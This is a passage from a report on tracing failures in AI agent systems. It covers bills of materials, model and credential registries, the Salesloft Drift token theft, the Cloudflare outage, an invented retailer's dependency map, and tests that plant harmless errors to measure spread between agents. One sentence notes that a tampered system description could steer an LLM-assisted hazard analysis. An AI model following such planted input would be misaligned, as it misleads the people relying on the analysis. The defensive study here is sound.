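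Most bills of materials use one of two open file formats, SPDX or CycloneDX, and CISA advises buyers to accept either. Both can record more than the governments ask for. SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for AI models and datasets, can record which dataset a model was trained on, and includes a field for autonomy. CycloneDX can hold a model card, which summarises a model's purpose, tests and limits, and can list keys and tokens with their expiry dates. A firm that wants these optional fields will probably have to write them into its contracts.

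### ISO/IEC 42001 and model registries

The management standard ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations rather than individual products. Its control on resource documentation calls for a record of the resources an AI system needs at each stage of its life, and related controls cover data, tools, computing equipment and people. This is broader than a bill of materials and the most natural place to record devices and internal owners. But the standard does not prescribe a machine-readable format or a fixed set of fields, and an organisation may exclude a control if it can justify doing so. A certificate is therefore evidence that an organisation keeps records, but only weak evidence that it could use them to find every copy of a given version of a component within an hour.

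*Model registry* has two meanings. Inside a firm, it is a system that stores each trained version of a model with the data and settings that produced it, so that engineers can see what changed and return to an earlier version. It can also mean a government database. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models register them with national governments before release. The entries would cover the developer, the model's size and architecture, the data and computing power used to train it, its security, and the results of safety tests.

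McKernon and colleagues designed this registry for oversight of a few powerful models, and it would be a poor tool for tracing a failure. Developers would check their entries only twice a year, so if a supplier changed a model and the agents using it began to fail within hours, the entry might be six months old. The proposed fields also do not include the firms that use each model, so a regulator could not look up whom to warn.

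### Registries of machine identities

Credentials need their own list because a program may hold several or share one with other programs. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) propose the Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy, a framework for managing the identities under which software acts. Its registry records each identity's owner, business purpose, creation date, access rights, connected systems and next review date. Staff must register an identity before it is used and revoke its credentials when they retire it.

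The two kinds of list complement each other, because bills of materials lack the owner and the access rights. The evidence for urgency is weaker. Kurtz and Krawiecka write that machine identities outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1, but the estimates they cite range from about 17 to 1 to 144 to 1, which suggests that the surveys count different things. Several of the figures come from companies that sell tools for managing such identities, including Entro and CyberArk. In a survey they cite of more than 900 executives and technical staff, about 46% relied on shared keys for authentication between agents. If that is even roughly right, many firms could not tell from a key which agent had used it.

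*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes registering AI systems and data assets together. Each entry would name a legally responsible person or company and include a machine-readable contract, which software would check as the agent acts. This would help with tracing because an agent and its data would appear in one place, with somebody answerable for both. The paper also makes the much broader argument that such a register is a precondition for any legal and economic system that includes autonomous machines, but a firm trying to find out which agents read a faulty dataset does not need to accept that.

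The operator of such a registry would control which agents could do business, and lawyers and software companies would gain work writing and maintaining contracts. Data holders might also profit, because the proposal treats agents and data as property and aims to settle who owns the value they produce. Small firms and open-source developers would probably bear the cost of registration and benefit less. These uneven effects don't make a joint registry a bad idea, but a firm can get much of the tracing benefit by using the same part numbers in its own lists.

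Put together, the frameworks supply most of the fields:

| Kind of part | Fields that matter for tracing | Best source of the fields | What the firm must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Producer, exact version, hash, predecessor, training data | G7 list | Internal owner, contract end date |
| Dataset | Origin, hash, parent dataset, sensitivity | G7 list | Snapshot date, who can change it |
| Device | Maker, model, software version | Hardware bill of materials, which the G7 list links to | Owner, location, end of support |
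| Credential | Owner, purpose, access rights, connected systems | Kurtz and Krawiecka's registry | Expiry, allowed network addresses, who can revoke it |
| Software, including agents | Producer, version, hash, included components | CISA's list | Owner, permissions, degree of autonomy |

### Testing the fields on the Salesloft Drift theft

Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. To pass information from these chats to other services, Drift held tokens for the businesses' accounts there, especially on Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker entered the company's code repositories between March and June 2025, then reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and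 colleagues, 2025) dates the resulting thefts from Salesforce accounts to 8–18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The attack reached the customers through a supplier they shared, not through one another. But Larsen and colleagues found that the attacker was searching the stolen data for passwords and cloud keys, any of which could have given access to more systems and turned the theft into a cascade.

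Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a timeline of the attack. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and copied the text of its support cases on 17 August, in just over three minutes. Salesloft cut the connections between Drift and Salesforce on 20 August and posted a notice, but Cloudflare did not learn that it was affected until 23 August. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no suspicious use of them. It told customers on 2 September.

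These dates limit what an inventory could have achieved. The data had gone three days before the supplier acted, so no quicker response could have saved it. A quicker response would, however, have shortened the period of more than a week in which the attacker could have tried the 104 tokens. Other customers' experiences make it possible to test particular fields:

| Field | What happened | What it could have changed |
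|---|---|---|
| Supplier, with a named person who follows its notices | Cloudflare learned of the problem three days after Salesloft's first notice | An investigation up to three days earlier |
| Connected systems | Until 28 August the public advice concerned Salesforce; Google then warned about every token connected to Drift | Immediate revocation of the remaining tokens, without a search |
| Who can revoke it | Salesloft cancelled the tokens it managed centrally, but customers had to cancel fixed keys themselves | No key left active because a customer assumed the supplier had cancelled it |
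| Expiry | The security company Zscaler stopped using Drift in July, but its token still worked in August | No theft, if the token had expired when use ended |
| Allowed network addresses | The identity company Okta accepted Drift's token only from listed addresses | The attempt failed |

CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reports that Zscaler planned to retire the token by the end of August and had delayed on purpose, to be sure that nothing still used it. A complete inventory would have listed the token and its planned end date, but the attacker would still have got in. Salesloft had also passed Zscaler's security questionnaire, so a "supplier reviewed" field would have given false reassurance.

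Only the last two fields in the table could have prevented a theft, and only if a system enforced them. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls the address restriction the most important control in Okta's defence, but says it took significant effort to set up and that many online services do not offer it. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*, written after a similar attack through another supplier, notes that both suppliers had declared their address ranges in advance, so the information was easy to get. Even so, neither the G7 list nor Kurtz and Krawiecka's registry fields include allowed addresses.

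A second Okta article, also called *The Salesloft incident*, argues that companies with a full view of their connected applications could fix the risk early, while the rest found out after the breach. Okta sells products that provide such a view. Okta's own escape depended on a rule limiting where a token would work, and Zscaler's loss shows that knowing about a token is not enough. A better reason to keep a list is that a firm cannot set expiry dates and address restrictions on tokens it has not found.

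Customers had pasted the 104 tokens into support messages, and Cloudflare had to write scanning tools to find them. An inventory would not have led Cloudflare straight to them, because it can record who is meant to hold a credential but not everywhere someone has copied it.

### A retailer with ten parts

This example uses an invented retailer that sells household goods online from one warehouse. One agent sets its prices and another orders its stock. Numbers in the last four columns refer to other parts in the list.

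| No. | Part | Version | Owner | Supplier | Built from | Permissions | Expiry or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hosted language model | "Latest"; exact version withheld | IT manager | AI developer | Withheld | None of its own | Contract ends June 2027 |
| 2 | Forecasting model | 4.2 | Data manager | In-house | 3, copy of 30 November 2026 | Reads 3 | Retraining every month |
| 3 | Sales dataset | New copy every night | Data manager | In-house | Sales records from 8 | Only 8 can add records | Records deleted after three years |
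| 4 | Store of supplier documents | None; files change daily | Purchasing manager | About 60 suppliers | Price lists and contracts | Suppliers can add files | Review in March 2027 |
| 5 | Pricing agent | 2.1 | Pricing manager | Software company | 1 | Those of 10 | Review in January 2027 |
| 6 | Purchasing agent | 1.7 | Purchasing manager | Software company | 1 | Those of 10 | Review in January 2027 |
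| 7 | Tool server | 0.9.3 | IT manager | Open-source project | 38 packages, on an attached SBOM | Passes agents' requests to 2, 3, 4 and 8 | Review in March 2027 |
| 8 | Shop system | Supplier updates it weekly | Operations manager | Online software company | Unknown | Holds prices, stock and orders | Contract ends December 2027 |
| 9 | Warehouse scanners (40) | 5.3 on 34 devices, 5.1 on 6 | Warehouse manager | Device maker | Attached hardware list | Change stock counts in 8 | Support ends December 2028 |
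| 10 | Credential shared by 5 and 6 | Issued May 2025 | Nobody | IT team | Not applicable | Reads 2, 3 and 4; changes prices and places orders in 8 | None |

The list already helps staff respond to some urgent problems. If the device maker announces a fault in scanner software 5.1, the warehouse manager knows that six devices need attention. Under CISA's guidance, the two versions would have separate entries. If the forecasts go wrong after a retraining, the data manager can return to version 4.1 and compare the two copies of the sales data. If the AI developer reports a fault in its language model, the retailer knows that both agents depend on it and the forecasting model does not.

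The entry "latest" is a problem, however, because the developer can replace the model overnight, and the retailer would have no record of the change to compare with a sudden run of odd prices. The retailer also can't calculate a hash, because it never receives the model's files. CISA acknowledges a similar problem with online software in general, which changes so often that producing a new bill of materials each time might overwhelm both sides. The retailer's best option is to ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes.

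The worst entry is part 10, the credential that both agents share. It has no owner and no expiry date, and it gives both agents every permission that either needs, so the pricing agent can place orders and the purchasing agent can change prices. The shop system records the same credential for both, so nobody can tell from its records which agent acted. The IT team can revoke the credential in a minute, but that would stop both agents. Giving each agent its own credential with narrower permissions would be an easy improvement, but the retailer has not done this yet.

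### What a list cannot show

The inventory contains no rates or delays, so nobody could use it to work out how fast a disturbance would grow. The pricing agent's entry would look the same whether the agent changed prices once a day or once a second. The inventory also shows that the agent can change a price, but not that a rival's program will respond, and the rival's program is not listed. The "built from" and "permissions" columns show some links inside the firm, but the firm needs a map to find the loops among them.

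Parts the retailer doesn't own can also share a hidden cause of failure. The language model and the shop system come from different companies, but both companies may rent computers from the same cloud provider, in the same building, so the retailer could lose both at once. The entries "withheld" and "unknown" at least show the retailer what to ask about.

An inventory is even harder to keep when agents start other agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that an agent may decide mid-task to split the work among several new agents, each with access needs that nobody can specify in advance. Suppose the purchasing agent handles 30 orders a day and starts five helpers for each, which compare suppliers for two minutes and then disappear. That makes 150 new agents a day, or about 13,500 between quarterly reviews. If the orders do not overlap, helpers exist for only 60 of the day's 1,440 minutes, so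 a scan at a random moment would find none of them 96% of the time.

The retailer can still list the purchasing agent as the parent, with limits on how many helpers it may start and what they may do. Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend credentials that software issues for a single task and cancels when the task ends. This would also leave a record of each helper. To reconstruct what the helpers did, the retailer would need something closer to the record described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026), which has one entry for every handoff between agents.

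## Mapping the links and finding the loops

A dependency map is an inventory of parts with the links between them added. Once the map is made, two simple procedures find everything that a failed part can affect and every group of parts that can contain a loop. Finding the links is much harder. All five loops in the retailer's map pass through customers or suppliers, so a map of only the ten inventoried parts would contain no loops.

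### From a list to a map

Each part becomes a node, and each link becomes an arrow from the part that changes to the part it affects. The arrow often points the opposite way from how engineers describe the link. For example, they say that a forecasting model trains on sales data, but the arrow runs from the data to the model because that is the direction in which an error passes.

Each arrow needs labels for its kind, its delay, how often it operates and any check on it. The retailer's map needs five kinds of arrow: trains on, calls, authenticates with, reads or writes, and reacts to. "Reacts to" covers people and programs that respond to something they can see, such as a price. Reid and colleagues argue that the governance available for a link depends on which organisational boundaries it crosses, so it also helps to mark the arrows that leave the firm.

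Some parts of the system need to be split into several nodes. The retailer's shop system holds prices, stock counts and sales records, so the map has a node for each. A single node would have an arrow in from the pricing agent and an arrow out to the sales dataset, which would wrongly suggest that changing a price rewrites the sales figures.

The tool server causes a similar problem because it relays everything the agents send and receive. If every arrow ran through it, anything the pricing agent sent would appear able to reach the purchasing agent. Drawing those arrows straight from sender to receiver is safer. The server then gets its own arrow to each agent, because both agents stop working if it fails.

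Inventories can also omit entire types of components. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) divides AI systems into eleven layers, from hardware and power supply up to cooperating agents, and these layers make a useful checklist. The retailer's inventory omits power, operating systems and monitoring.

The table lists the retailer's links, with invented delays, rates and checks. The numbering follows the inventory. Customers, suppliers and rivals' pricing programs have no numbers because the inventory does not list them.

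| From | To | Kind | Delay | Rate | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records (8) | Sales dataset (3) | Writes | Up to a day | Nightly | Row count |
| Sales dataset (3) | Forecasting model (2) | Reads | Minutes | Nightly | None |
| Sales dataset (3) | Forecasting model (2) | Trains on | Up to a month | Monthly | Comparison with last version |
| Forecasting model (2) | Pricing agent (5) | Calls | Seconds | Every morning | None |
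| Forecasting model (2) | Purchasing agent (6) | Calls | Seconds | 30 a day | None |
| Pricing agent (5) | Prices (8) | Writes | Seconds | Every morning | Minimum price, no maximum |
| Prices (8) | Rivals' pricing programs | Reacts to | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Prices (8), stock counts (8), rivals' programs | Customers | Reacts to | Minutes to days | All day | None |
| Customers | Sales records (8) | Writes | Seconds | Every sale | Payment check |
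| Sales records (8) | Stock counts (8) | Writes | Seconds | Every sale | None |
| Purchasing agent (6) | Suppliers | Writes | Minutes | 30 orders a day | Manager approves large orders |
| Suppliers | Scanners (9) | Reads | About five days | Every delivery | Delivery note |
| Scanners (9) | Stock counts (8) | Writes | Seconds | Every item | None |
| Suppliers | Supplier documents (4) | Writes | Days or weeks | Daily | None |
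| Supplier documents (4) | Purchasing agent (6) | Reads | Seconds | Every order | None |
| Hosted model (1) | Both agents (5, 6) | Calls | Seconds | Every task | None |
| Tool server (7) | Both agents (5, 6) | Calls | Seconds | Every task | None |
| Shared credential (10) | Both agents (5, 6) | Authenticates with | None | Every task | None |

This makes 15 nodes and 23 arrows, eight of which start or end outside the firm.

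### Following a failure

*Reachability* is the set of parts that a failure can affect. The procedure has three steps:

1. Mark the failed part.
2. Follow every arrow that leaves it and mark the parts at the other end.
3. Repeat from each newly marked part until no new ones turn up.

Following the arrows backwards gives everything that could have caused a fault, which helps with diagnosis.

Suppose the six handheld scanners with older software start missing items. The inventory shows a problem with six devices, but the map shows that it can reach every other node except the hosted model, the tool server and the credential. That list is too long to be much help without the delays. With them, the map shows that the fault can change the shop's prices in about a day. Wrong stock counts hide products from customers within minutes, the lost sales enter the dataset that night, and the pricing agent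 uses the new forecast in the morning.

Adding up delays would be a better guide to how far to trace connections than counting steps. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) quotes a practitioner who wants to see an application's second- and third-degree connections. But the route from scanners to prices has seven steps, so a third-degree view would stop at the sales records. Steps also differ in how long they take, and the one from sales data to a retrained model can take a month.

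Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, turn reachability into an automatic rule for banks. When an agent fails a test, software blocks every agent downstream of it. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten running. They prove that the rule blocks exactly the agents downstream of a failure on the map, which they call a containment guarantee, but harm can still spread along a link missing from the map. The rule also suits maps without loops, which their method requires. On the retailer's map, it would shut down both agents because of a faulty scanner.

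### Finding the loops

A *strongly connected component* is a group of parts in which each can reach all the others. Every loop lies inside one, so the components show where to look:

1. Pick a part and list everything it can reach.
2. List everything that can reach it.
3. The parts on both lists form its component. Set them aside and start again with the rest.

A component with two or more parts contains at least one loop. A part on its own has a loop only if it has an arrow to itself, as when an agent rereads its own notes.

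Among the ten inventoried parts, no two can reach each other, so there are no loops. Adding customers, suppliers and rivals joins twelve of the 15 nodes into one component with five loops:

| Loop | Path | Time per round | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Sales data → forecast → pricing agent → prices → customers → sales records → sales data | About a day | Opposes the change |
| Rivals | As above, but prices → rivals' programs → customers | A day or more | Reinforces it |
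| Stock | Sales data → forecast → purchasing agent → suppliers → scanners → stock → customers → sales records → sales data | About six days | Reinforces it |
| Supplier terms | Purchasing agent → suppliers → supplier documents → purchasing agent | Weeks | Depends on the suppliers |
| Selling out | Customers → sales records → stock → customers | Minutes | Opposes it |

A loop's direction depends on how many of its links turn an increase into a decrease. The loop reinforces a change if that number is even, including zero, and counteracts it if the number is odd. The price loop has one such link, because a strong forecast raises the price (assuming the agent works that way) and a higher price reduces sales. The stock loop has none, because empty shelves reduce sales, which lowers the forecast, shrinks orders and leaves the shelves emptier. Experiments are needed to measure how strong any of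 these loops is.

The loop through rivals is easy to overlook because the pricing agent has no permission to read competitors' prices. It reacts to them only indirectly, through their effect on the retailer's own customers. If rivals follow the retailer's price up, fewer customers leave, the forecast stays high, and the agent raises the price again.

Listing every loop works for a map this small, but ten agents that can all message one another form more than 1.1 million distinct loops. In that case, the practical approach is to test and limit the whole component as a unit.

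Narayanan and Nagaraj "unroll" loops by drawing a separate copy of each looping agent for every round, up to a maximum that the controlling software enforces. This works well for an agent that may revise its answer three times, but not for the retailer's loops, because no software can limit how many times customers respond to a price.

The three nodes outside the component are the hosted model, the tool server and the shared credential. They have arrows out and none in, so the loops do not affect them, but they are *single points of dependence* because losing any one of them stops both agents. An analyst can find such nodes on a larger map by deleting each node in turn and checking which others lose something they cannot replace. For this test, the arrows need another label to show whether an agent with two incoming arrows needs both services or only one of them. If the agents' repeated requests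 could overload the tool server, the map also needs arrows from the agents to the server, which would make the server part of a loop.

### Ways to find the links

Interviews and documents are the natural place to start, and only an interview is likely to reveal that a manager copies rivals' prices into a spreadsheet. But they are slow, and people do not know all of their own dependencies. For *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) spent many hours tracing by hand the models and datasets behind a single language model, without getting close to a complete graph. Their automated search found dependencies that some of the models' own developers had not known about.

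Source code contains the links that developers created deliberately. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads an agent's code and maps the models, tools, memory and other agents it can use. In a sample of 100 projects, the program found 1,008 relationships, while a tool from Cisco found 22. Two other tools listed more than 4,500 components between them but did not record which agents used which components.

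The program takes a median of 14 seconds per project on a large server. Wang and colleagues checked 100 of its security warnings by hand and rejected 27, but 25 of those still followed a real path through the code. The error was mostly in the program's rating of how dangerous the path was, which matters less for a map. The program reads only Python code written with one of five frameworks, and it can miss tools that an agent connects to while running. It also leaves out finished products such as Claude Code, which may be most of what an ordinary firm uses.

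Network and call logs record the links that systems have used, with their actual delays and rates. They omit links that nobody has used yet, so a month of logs could miss an emergency fallback or an annual stocktake. They also cover only the firm's own systems, so the retailer's logs would show its price change and a later change in sales, but not the rival's program in between. According to *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, governance experts often find traces of an agent's decisions more important than plain logs, because the traces include the tools it called. Someone has to store these records and persuade suppliers to share theirs.

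System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the allied cyber agencies recommend, starts from the harm. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes it as a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a four-step handbook. Analysts list the commands that could be unsafe, then work out how each could come about. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI, then inverts each hazard to get a rule the system must obey.

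In the retailer's case, the purchasing agent controls stock by placing orders. Drawing the feedback it receives shows that its credential lets it read forecasts, sales and supplier documents, but not stock counts. A map of existing links would not reveal this missing link. The unsafe command here is a failure to reorder a product that has sold out, and the likely cause is that the agent cannot tell a lack of stock from a lack of demand. The rule that follows from this hazard is that the agent must not count days without stock as days without demand.

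STPA takes a lot of work. Teams find its documents a burden to produce and maintain even for a system of five components, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) says that the effort required, rather than any lack of value, limits the method's use. Language models can do some of the work, but when the same paper applied STPA to a tool that uses them this way, it found new hazards, including that a tampered system description could steer the whole analysis.

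Agentology is a diagramming language from the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) use one type of diagram to show who interacts with whom. It has different symbols for predictable programs, probabilistic agents and people, and a special line for coordination through the environment, which could show customers and rivals responding to a price. A second type shows the order of events, with dashed arrows for feedback that reinforces or inhibits. Darius and colleagues warn that feedback is necessary but not sufficient for *emergent* behaviour, which is behaviour of the whole that nobody could deduce from the parts.

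These diagrams are easy to draw and good for explaining a loop to a board. But the notation has no standard labels for delay, rate or checks, and the diagrams can only show links that someone in the room knows about. A firm the size of the retailer would probably do best to map its agents from code and logs, map customers and suppliers through interviews, and reserve STPA for the stock loop, where it has already produced a finding.

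### Public maps of model and dataset ancestry

Researchers have been mapping how AI models descend from one another since at least 2023, when *Ecosystem Graphs* drew models, datasets and applications as nodes, with arrows for their dependencies. Its early analysis covered 128 models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covered 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. One family, which started from an IBM model, had 147 members over five generations. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) also mapped applications, linking 12,180 software projects to 3,988 language models and 708 datasets.

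The site has grown faster than its documentation. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, counted 2,942,466 public models. They generated bills of materials for the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. These bills averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness, and about 39% named a dataset. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that across 1.9 million models, including obscure ones, 29.6% named the model they were built on and only 7.1% named their training data. A map built from these declarations is therefore missing most of its arrows.

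Family trees also leave out most of the ways in which models influence one another. Adhikesaven and colleagues used an AI agent to search papers, code and documentation for four well-documented models and everything they were built from. Their map had 2,526 nodes and 9,112 links, with chains up to eight steps long. They verified 1,654 links leading to the four models. One model inherited another's internal settings in only 28 of these, while in 350 a model or dataset had helped to generate, filter or otherwise process training data. For example, a classifier trained on ratings by Meta's Llama chose mathematical web pages used to train the small model SmolLM3, whose documentation does not mention Llama.

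This map is a lower bound because it contains only what developers disclosed. An alternative is to infer ancestry from the models themselves, but *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that no intermediate model is missing. That is a strong assumption for a public site where anyone can delete a model or keep one private.

Public maps are better at revealing common causes than loops. In Adhikesaven and colleagues' map, the Qwen family directly shaped the training of 167 later models and datasets, and Llama shaped 157. A firm choosing a backup model could check whether it shares an ancestor with its main model. The retailer can't do this because its supplier withholds the ancestry of the hosted model.

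The family trees contain no loops because a model cannot descend from a later one. If version 1 of a model writes web pages that help to train version 2, the map has two nodes and an arrow from the first to the second. A loop appears only when an analyst merges the versions into one node for the whole product. Anyone looking for feedback through training data would first have to merge versions this way, which is the opposite of unrolling.

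At this size, drawing the map stops being useful. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) notes that dense networks can become unreadable as flat diagrams and proposes a three-dimensional display. Adhikesaven and colleagues instead query the map as a database, which seems better because neither of the two procedures above needs a picture.

### Testing the map on the Cloudflare outage

On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare disrupted a large part of the internet for about three hours. Cloudflare passes its customers' web traffic through a proxy, software that uses a machine-learning model to judge whether each request comes from a bot. The model depends on a file that lists its *features*, the traits of each request that it uses as input. According to Cloudflare (2025), the permissions change put duplicate entries into that file, which then grew too large and crashed the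 proxy.

The account makes it possible to estimate which links a map drawn the day before would have held:

| Link | What happened | On the map? |
|---|---|---|
| Database permissions → query | The query could see a second set of tables and returned duplicates | Probably not |
| Query → feature file | The file went from about 60 features to over 200 | Yes |
| Feature file → bot-detection module | The module hit its limit of 200 and failed | Yes, with the limit as a check |
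| Bot-detection module → proxy | The newer proxy returned error pages | Yes |
| Proxy → data storage and login services | Both services failed for many users | Yes |
| Storage and human-verification services → customer dashboard | Most users could not log in | Yes |
| Slow logins → repeated logins | After the repair, a backlog and retries slowed the dashboard again | Probably not |
| Errors → debugging software → slower responses | Debugging tools used up processing power | Probably not |

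The map would have included most of the cascade but not its start. People mapping permissions usually worry that a program will lose access it needs. Here the query gained access, and its author had assumed it would only ever have access to one set of tables. The map would probably also have missed two ways in which a failure adds load to a system already under strain. One of these, the repeated logins, forms a loop.

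The limit of 200 features shows why a "check" label needs more detail. This check brought down the proxy because the software had no safe way to respond when a file exceeded the limit. A reviewer would have found the limit reassuring, since it was more than three times the normal number of features. The label should therefore record what the system does when a check fails, such as whether it keeps the old file or stops. Cloudflare has since said it will treat the configuration files it generates as warily as files from users.

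The map would have been most useful for showing how quickly changes pass along each link. Cloudflare was introducing the permissions change gradually, but software rebuilt the feature file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. Sorting the links by speed and reach would have put this file near the top, even if nobody had predicted how it might fail.

The map might also have shortened the diagnosis. Only some of the database had the new permissions at first, so each new file might be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack. They began investigating manually at 11:32 and were confident by 13:37 that the file was the trigger. With the map, they could have followed the arrows back from the failing services to the proxy, the file and a database that had changed at 11:05. But an accurate map could also have misled them. Cloudflare's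 status page, which runs entirely on other companies' systems, happened to fail at the same time. The map would have shown no link between the two failures, so an attack would have seemed even more likely.

Cloudflare's customers had often overlooked their dependence on Cloudflare. ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring service, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected by the outage. A firm that had bought access to both, as backups for each other, could have lost both at once.

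### How quickly a map goes out of date

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat evidence that a system is reliable as expired once its model, documents or tools change. The same applies to a map of the system's links. Suppose each of the retailer's 23 links has a 1% chance of changing on any day. The chance that the whole map is still right is 79% after one day and 20% after a week. By the end of a quarter, about 14 links will have changed, so a map updated only quarterly would by then be wrong about most of them.

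Automatic scanning helps detect recorded changes. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose rescanning agents' settings on a fixed schedule and whenever someone edits them, and regularly querying suppliers' systems for model changes. These checks don't capture the changing links of an agent that picks a different tool for each task. Keeping up with that agent would mean redrawing the map many times a day, and each version would describe a task that had already finished.

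A map of what agents are permitted to do is more stable, because it changes only when somebody changes their permissions. On the retailer's map of links in use, a misleading supplier document needs ten steps and about six days to affect prices. But the shared credential also lets the purchasing agent change prices, although it normally doesn't, so the permitted route has two steps and could take seconds. However, a permission map also includes many links that agents never use, and therefore many loops that never run.

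The parts of the map can then be updated on different schedules. Software can update the list of permitted links whenever settings change, compare it daily with the links in the logs, and raise an alarm if an unlisted link is used. People need to review links through customers, suppliers and rivals, perhaps every quarter and after each incident. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for firms that had worked around the Cloudflare outage, including whether anyone had set up new services or supplier accounts "just for now". Temporary links like these often become permanent without anyone adding them to the map.

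Pan and colleagues want research to produce measured estimates of how failures spread, "not drawn diagrams". That is a reasonable goal, but someone has to decide which pairs of parts to measure, and 15 nodes have 210 possible arrows between them. The retailer's map reduces these to 23. A permission map can't rule out any arrows for an agent that may use any tool it finds on the open internet, so the firm would first have to give the agent a list of approved tools.

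## Measuring how far one failure spreads

A dependency map shows where a failure could spread. To measure how often it does spread, testers can plant a harmless, recognisable error in a copy of the system and count how many agents act on it. Published experiments have found results ranging from almost no spread to complete spread. The extent depends heavily on whether the error looks like an instruction and whether agents have any way to check it, so a firm needs to test its own agents with the kinds of error they are likely to meet.

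### Planting an error and counting who adopts it

Suppose an insurer has 200 agents that handle claims and wants to know what would happen if one of them got a fact wrong. (The insurer and its figures are invented.) Its testers could work in an isolated copy of the system:

1. Run the copy normally, to see how often agents go wrong anyway.
2. Choose a false statement that is harmless and could not turn up by chance, such as a new payment limit for a policy that does not exist.
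3. Put the statement into one agent's output and list every agent that receives it.
4. Count the recipients that rely on it in their own work. An agent that mentions the statement only to reject it has not adopted it.
5. Repeat many times, then change one thing at a time: where the error starts, who reads whom, and which checks are on.

The reproduction number is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. It equals the number of other agents that receive each output multiplied by the chance that each adopts the error. If six agents receive each output and a quarter of them adopt the error, the reproduction number is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5.

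Shared dependencies need a separate test because they call for different repairs than errors that spread through messages. The testers block all messages between agents and introduce an error into something many agents use, such as a tool server that then returns the wrong exchange rate. Any agent that goes wrong does so because of the server. The testers then restore the messages but give the wrong rate to only one agent. If other agents go wrong, the error is spreading through messages.

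Agents behave differently from run to run, so a few runs in which an error doesn't spread prove little. If it doesn't spread in any of 20 runs, the true rate of spread could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). The upper limit falls to 5% after 60 such runs and to 1% after about 300. These figures count runs, not agents, so three agents that copy one another in a single run count as one observation.

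Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe a similar test for a manufacturer in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier Gradient Institute report on agents that all belong to one organisation. Testers put one wrong figure into a demand forecast and add up the cost of the unneeded materials, overtime and shipping. They then show the resulting plans to a supply-chain manager and time how long the manager takes to trace the problem to that figure. The timing is a valuable addition because an error keeps spreading until somebody finds its source.

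To study rare failures, Reid and colleagues prefer deliberately disrupting the system to running it normally thousands of times. Testers might switch off a tool, withhold information from one agent, or add an agent that malfunctions.

### What can make a test misleading

A test can run smoothly and still measure the wrong thing, so Reid and colleagues ask testers to consider five kinds of *validity*. The table applies each kind to the insurer's test.

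| Validity | Question | How the insurer's test could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant cases? | Testers plant wrong numbers, but real errors are often missing details |
| Criterion | Do the results match a trusted measure? | A language model counts the adopters, and people who read the same messages disagree with it |
| Construct | Does the test measure what it is meant to? | Agents repeat a marker word without relying on it |
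| External | Will the results hold in real use? | Test agents have three tools and ten minutes, while live agents have thirty tools and run for months |
| Consequential | What follows if the result is wrong? | The insurer drops human approval because a weak test found no spread |

The test agents also need the same set-up as the live ones. Rewording a prompt or adding a tool can change the group's behaviour so much that the test in effect covers a different agent. Reid and colleagues suggest rewording prompts without changing their meaning to see whether the results hold.

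They also suggest multiplying a failure rate from a simulation by a *safety factor*, which should be larger for complex settings that the simulation may represent badly. They do not say how to calculate the factor, and its effect depends heavily on which number the testers multiply. Suppose a test finds a reproduction number of 0.6, which means an average of 2.5 failures in total. Doubling that total gives five failures, but doubling the reproduction number gives 1.2, at which one failure can spread through almost a third of a large fleet. Doubling the reproduction number is safer, because a simulation that gets one handoff wrong probably gets the others wrong in the same way.

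Testing should move in stages from simple simulations to a realistic, isolated copy of the system, then a small pilot, and then full use with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of the previous one, the firm should find out why before going further. Pilots can be misleading because staff who are watching closely may fix coordination problems that will reappear when they stop watching.

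### Why a planted error spread everywhere while other errors shrank

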